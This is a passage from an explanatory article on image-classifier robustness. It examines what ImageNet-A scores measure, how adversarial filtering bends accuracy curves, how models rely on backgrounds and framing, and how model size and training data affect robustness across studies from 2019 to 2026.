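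Shi and colleagues showed this by reversing the home advantage. With ordinary ImageNet as the standard test, models trained on YFCC looked more robust than ImageNet models. With a standard test made from YFCC images, the ImageNet models looked more robust. The researchers therefore predict shifted accuracy from both tests together:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ logit(x) + w₂ logit(y) + b)

The inputs x and y are a model's accuracies on the two standard tests, and w₁, w₂ and b come from fitting the formula to many models. The function expit, the inverse of the logit, turns the result back into an accuracy. By this measure, the average effective robustness of YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77, and that of models trained on 15 million LAION images fell from 5.96 to zero.

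The two groups agree that the training images account for the difference, but they disagree about whether to call it robustness. If a model handles sketches well because the web is full of sketches, Fang and colleagues count that as a gain in robustness, while Shi and colleagues count it as accuracy on familiar material. One could object to the second view because a test made from LAION images may contain some sketches and drawings, so correcting for it could remove part of a real gain. Neither group settles the question for ImageNet-A, which Shi and colleagues also excluded because of its filtering.

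### Scores from 2019 to 2026

Wortsman and colleagues set the record of 94.17% in 2022 with model soups, a method that fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model with different settings and averages their weights into a single network. Models like this one train on ImageNet's labels, so their scores belong in a separate group from zero-shot scores.

| Year of model | Model | Method | ImageNet-A |
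|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | ResNeXt-101 with Instagram images | Trained on ImageNet labels | 61.0% |
| 2019 | Noisy Student | Trained on ImageNet labels | 83.7% |
| 2022 | Model soups | Trained on ImageNet labels | 94.17% |
| 2021 | CLIP, best model | Zero-shot | 77.1% |
| 2025 | MobileCLIP2-L | Zero-shot | 69.0% |
| 2025 | SigLIP2-L | Zero-shot | 84.3% |
| 2025 | Seed1.5-ViT | Zero-shot | 85.5% |
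| 2026 | TuringViT-24L | Zero-shot | 89.7% |

The last four scores come from *TuringViT*, a June 2026 report by XPeng's Foundation Model Team on an image encoder that the Chinese carmaker uses in its cars and robots. Among these four models, more training data did not mean a higher score. SigLIP2-L trained on 10 billion image-text pairs, Seed1.5-ViT on 4.8 billion, MobileCLIP2-L on 1.9 billion and TuringViT on 0.85 billion. Input size may explain part of the ranking, since MobileCLIP2-L takes 224-pixel images and SigLIP2-L 384-pixel ones, while the other two accept varying sizes.

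TuringViT's figure of 0.85 billion also excludes the data used to train other models that helped train it. TuringViT first learned to imitate the features of an older CLIP-style model, and other AI models wrote many of its captions.

The XPeng team also ran controlled experiments on a smaller version, TuringViT-18L. They started with 25 million images and added one improvement at a time.

| Training recipe | Image-text pairs (millions) | ImageNet-A |
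|---|---|---|
| Original web captions, fixed image size | 25 | 45.6% |
| + captions rewritten by AI models | 25 | 57.2% |
| + varying image sizes | 25 | 75.0% |
| + augmentation | 25 | 75.4% |
| + removal of poor pairs | 20 | 78.5% |

Accuracy rose by 33 points while the number of images fell by a fifth. Varying the image size produced the largest gain, which is consistent with the large effect of resolution on models trained only on ImageNet-1K. Better captions came next, and removing five million poor image-text pairs then added three points.

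Using the full recipe, the team increased the data from 20 million pairs to 100 million and then 850 million. Accuracy rose at each step and showed no sign of levelling off, with especially large gains on ImageNet-A and on objects in unusual positions. But each model made ten passes through its data, so the largest run also had about 42 times as much training as the smallest. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of new images from that of longer training.

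More data probably raised accuracy on ImageNet-A less than the recipe did. TuringViT-18L scored 84.4% after training on the 850 million pairs, about six points more than with 20 million, though the larger run also included an extra stage at the images' full resolution. A short final stage on two million samples, a mix of captioned video clips and still images, then raised the score to 87.9%.

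## Whether higher ImageNet-A accuracy shows greater robustness

ImageNet-A consists of pictures that one network, ResNet-50, misclassified, rather than a general sample of difficult pictures. This selection makes accuracy rise unusually fast once models improve on ResNet-50, and it favours models whose mistakes differ from ResNet-50's.

### The bend in the accuracy curve

Taori and colleagues plotted the ImageNet-A accuracy of 204 models against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the ordinary images score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ordinary images comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. On test sets that weren't built by selecting images a model got wrong, accuracy drops less at first, but later models recover the loss slowly.

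Much of the bend follows arithmetically from how the test photographs are chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter model classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and researchers keep the other 100 as a new test. Models A and B also classify 900 of the 1,000 correctly. Model A repeats 95 of the filter model's 100 mistakes, while model B repeats only 40 and makes its other 60 mistakes on different photographs. A therefore scores 5% on the new test and B scores 60%, although they are equally accurate on the full 1,000.

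If a model C classifies 950 correctly, it makes only 50 mistakes, so it scores at least 50% on the new test even if all 50 are in it. In general, if the filter model has error rate e and a better model has error rate e′, the better model scores at least 1 − e′/e on the filtered test. With e at 10%, roughly ResNet-50's error rate on the 200 classes, each additional point of ordinary accuracy raises this minimum by ten points. The guarantee doesn't strictly hold for ImageNet-A, whose photographs came from other sources than the ordinary test images, but Taori and colleagues observed a similar slope.

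The same thing happened with SWAG, a language test of everyday inference also built with adversarial filtering. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues took this as further evidence that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for the models of their time.

The bend matters a great deal for CLIP's 74-point lead over a ResNet-101. Both models match ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet almost exactly, and the filter affects the comparison most at that accuracy. The ResNet-101 resembles model A, and CLIP, with its very different training data, resembles model B. But selection can't explain all of CLIP's advantage, because CLIP also had large leads on tests of sketches and unusually placed objects, which are not collections of ResNet-50's mistakes.

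### Correlation with general accuracy

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether tests presented as measures of AI safety capture anything beyond general capability. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on ImageNet-A, was a co-author. Across 63 image models, ImageNet-A accuracy had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Resistance to projected gradient descent, a standard perturbation attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, had a correlation of −41.8% with ordinary accuracy. They concluded that ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct in earlier models but is now hard to tell apart from overall performance.

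Both figures are Spearman correlations, which compare only the order of the models. A curve that always rises gives 100% however sharply it bends, so the high correlation is compatible with the bend. It is also compatible with sizeable differences between models of similar ordinary accuracy, such as the eight-point gap between CAFormer and ConvFormer. These differences hardly change the order because the 63 models, of which CLIP is only one, range from small networks for phones to very large transformers.

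The two correlations are hard to compare because they come from different models. Nearly all the models in the attack test were adversarially trained. Of the 64 listed, 52 are versions of four ResNet-type networks, and these versions differ mainly in the perturbations they were trained against. Stronger adversarial training tends to lower ordinary accuracy, so this collection would probably give a negative correlation even if greater capability did not weaken a model's resistance to attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which larger ImageNet models generally resisted such attacks better.

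Still, there is good evidence that the two kinds of robustness are separate. Taori and colleagues measured effective robustness, which is accuracy beyond what the standard score predicts. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a close replica of the original test, had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to perturbation attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions such as noise and blur. A high ImageNet-A score is therefore a poor reason to expect resistance to a deliberate attack, as Noisy Student's 4.4% accuracy under attack had already suggested.

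One can accept the 97.9% and still value the gains. A camera system that recognises more odd photographs makes fewer mistakes, whether the improvement came from a robustness technique or from a better model overall. Ren and colleagues mostly agree, writing that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. They object to presenting such gains as separate progress on safety, and would rather see safety researchers work on problems that persist as models grow. I think they are right about research priorities, but that doesn't make the gain in reliability any smaller.

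### Framing and backgrounds

Part of ImageNet-A's difficulty comes from where the object sits in the picture and what surrounds it. In their zoom study, Taesiri and colleagues showed each model 324 versions of every photograph, at 36 sizes and nine positions, and counted the model as correct if any version produced the right label. They repeated the count with the 36 most useful versions.

| Model | One standard crop | Best of 36 | Best of 324 |
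|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.5% | 18% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1.75% | 31.4% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21% | 55.7% | 66.7% |
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet | 9.6% | 68.4% | 78.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.3% | 97.2% | 98.5% |

The last column is weak evidence of recognition, because 324 guesses are enough to cover all 200 classes. ResNet-50 still fails on a third of the photographs because it repeats the same wrong labels. The middle column is better evidence, since guessing would reach only 18%. ResNet-50 reaches 56%, so it can recognise many of these objects when the framing suits it. Both columns are upper bounds, because in actual use nobody picks out the version of each photograph that the model labels correctly.

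CLIP's lead over ResNet-50 shrank from 71 points with one crop to 41 with the best of 36 crops, though CLIP had little room left to improve. Zooming into the centre of the image raised the accuracy of every ImageNet-trained model in the study, but not CLIP's. Taesiri and colleagues suspect that some of the progress on ImageNet-A comes from models learning to zoom into the centre rather than to recognise objects in unusual forms.

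Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, attribute errors on ImageNet-A to large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds. They took 100 random ImageNet-A photographs and made heatmaps of the regions that influenced a ResNeXt-50's predictions. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, the highlighted region did not overlap the object. Ten volunteers then cropped the ImageNet-A photographs to the labelled objects. They discarded 127 because the photographs showed objects of several classes or because they couldn't find the labelled object even knowing the label.

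Cropping raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0% to 25.17%. Because cropping also makes objects fill more of the input, Li and colleagues ran a second test that kept each object close to its original size, and accuracy was 16.94%. They attribute those 17 points mainly to removing the background and the other eight to enlarging the object. Some of the 17 may come from the change in framing. But ResNeXt-101, which was not used in the filtering, gained more, rising from 5.85% to 34.80%.

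Backgrounds and small objects don't explain all of the classifiers' errors. Li and colleagues made another set of 3,286 photographs in which the object fills a normal share of the picture and ResNet-50 still fails. The best classifier they tested scored 49.6% on it. Two people who had practised on the classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600. So some objects are hard to classify in themselves, and a few are hard for people too.

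Whether better handling of backgrounds counts as robustness depends on how the classifier is used. Finding a small fox in a cluttered garden is a useful skill, but it matters much less in a system that locates objects before classifying them. Pictures with several valid objects pose a different problem, because a model may lose credit for naming something that is in the picture.

### Whether the gains carry over to other tests

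Taesiri and colleagues built a harder test, ImageNet-Hard, from images in seven existing test sets. They kept the images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong at all 324 framings, then had people check the doubtful labels. The final set has 10,980 images, and they estimate that 14.7% of them still have label problems.

When ImageNet-Hard was released in 2023, the best score on it was 39.0%, from the Noisy Student version of EfficientNet-L2 with 800-pixel inputs. The same network had scored 83.7% on ImageNet-A. The best CLIP model scored 77.1% on ImageNet-A but only 2.0% on ImageNet-Hard, where AlexNet scored 7.3%. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a nearly identical CLIP model got wrong, so the 2.0% is not a fair measure of CLIP, just as 0% on ImageNet-A was not a fair measure of ResNet-50. None of the 68 models from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains CLIP-style models on other data, reached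 16% on ImageNet-Hard.

CounterAnimal is a narrower test of whether CLIP relies on backgrounds that usually accompany an animal. To build it, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024, *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*) downloaded recent iNaturalist photographs, removed poor ones by hand and labelled the backgrounds. For each of 45 animals, they then compared the background on which a small CLIP model did best with the one on which it did worst. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

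All the CLIP models tested lost accuracy on the harder backgrounds. The table gives some of the results. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, shows how many times more often each model fails on the harder background.

| CLIP model, smallest first | Training data | Easier background | Harder background | Drop (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
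| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

Among models trained on LAION-2B, larger ones have smaller drops. For ViT-L/14, increasing the training data from 400 million image-text pairs to 2 billion makes little difference, but training on DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered set, nearly halves the drop. Wang and colleagues conclude that model size and data quality help but more data alone does not. But a harder background nearly doubles the errors of almost every model in the table, so the better models seem to make fewer mistakes on easy and hard backgrounds alike while depending on the background almost as much as the weaker ones.

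Accuracy dropped less for ImageNet-trained models than for CLIP models. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that CLIP's advantage depends on tests designed around ImageNet models. Their warning is fair, but CounterAnimal has the opposite bias, because they used a CLIP model's errors to decide which backgrounds counted as hard.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) object that a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model relies on the background. Their method divides a picture into coherent regions, hides each one from CLIP in turn, and measures how much the match between image and label weakens. By this measure, the background caused similar shares of a CLIP model's errors in CounterAnimal's easy and hard groups, 6.23% and 7.26%. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025)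 supports the objection with results from two strong CLIP models, which still had gaps of about 10 and 6 points after a method that isolates the object reduced the background's influence.

Agarwal and colleagues then built their own test, COVAR. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background, and also varied properties such as size, viewpoint and rotation, producing 396,000 images. Larger models were generally more accurate among the 18 CLIP-style models they tested. But between the ViT-L/14 and the much larger ViT-bigG/14, both trained on LAION-2B, accuracy on the new backgrounds rose only from 59.7% to 61.6%, and the share of errors driven by the background went from 16.9% to 17.8%. Both models made background-driven errors on about 7% of the images. Shrinking the object roughly halved both models' accuracy and raised the background's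 share of errors to about a third. The edited images may contain oddities, but the drop in accuracy on small objects fits what Li and colleagues found on ImageNet-A.

Zimmerli and colleagues covered the widest range of training data, testing 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their "attacks" were colour changes, geometric masks, added objects, corruptions and artistic styles, so the results say little about computed perturbations. They measured how often an alteration made a model fail on an image it had classified correctly. Taken separately, ten times more data went with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, and ten times more parameters with one 13.4 points lower. Larger models usually have more training data, so the researchers also fitted both together:

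failure rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(parameters)

In this fit, the effect of the amount of data almost disappears. The most robust model, with a failure rate of 10.3%, was the largest version of DINOv2, which learned without labels from 142 million curated images. Models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not beat it. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objectives matter more than raw scale. This conclusion fits their results on the amount of data, but it doesn't fit the large effect of model size very well. The models also differ in many other ways, so the formula doesn't isolate causes.

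### Positions on scale

The evidence that scale helps is strongest for model size. Larger models did better in the CounterAnimal and Zimmerli results, and *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger CLIP models were consistently better at telling members of a class from misleading look-alikes. Ren and colleagues come closest to saying that scale is enough. They expect properties that track capability to improve as models grow, but they do not extend this to perturbation attacks. COVAR is the main evidence against relying on size, because its larger models kept making background errors.

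Fang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues all put more weight on which data a model learns from than on how much. The best evidence for this comes from comparisons that hold the model fixed, such as the DataComp result above and the ten-point difference in ImageNet-A accuracy between CLIP models trained on two datasets of about the same size. I find these more convincing than comparisons across unrelated models. Quantity may still matter, since TuringViT kept improving as its data grew, although the amount of training grew too.

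Ren and colleagues' other claim, that ImageNet-A mostly measures general capability, holds well for broad rankings but less well for particular changes. For instance, larger inputs raised CAFormer's ImageNet-A score far more than its ordinary accuracy, though the gain seems to reflect better framing more than broad robustness.

In 2020, Taori and colleagues forecast that robustness on real data would probably need new algorithmic ideas and a better understanding of how training data affects it. They were writing about natural shifts in general, and had already seen models close the ImageNet-A gap quickly. Their forecast about data has held up well, but the one about algorithms is harder to judge. New methods clearly helped on ImageNet-A, though not always for the reasons people first gave. CLIP, released in 2021, looked like the new idea Taori and colleagues had called for, until Fang and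 colleagues traced most of its effective robustness to its training images. But masked autoencoders doubled the largest transformer's ImageNet-A score without any new images, and TuringViT gained more from its recipe than from extra data.

In 2021, CLIP's developers described their approach as a way to get around brittle generalisation, in the hope that a large and varied enough dataset would make almost any picture familiar. They also called that hope naive, citing CLIP's weak results on handwritten digits. The later zero-shot scores on ImageNet-A suggest that the approach largely works, but broad data can't correct a pattern that runs through the data. Most photographs of polar bears on the web probably show snow or ice, and training on five times as many web images reduced the CounterAnimal drop by less than two points.
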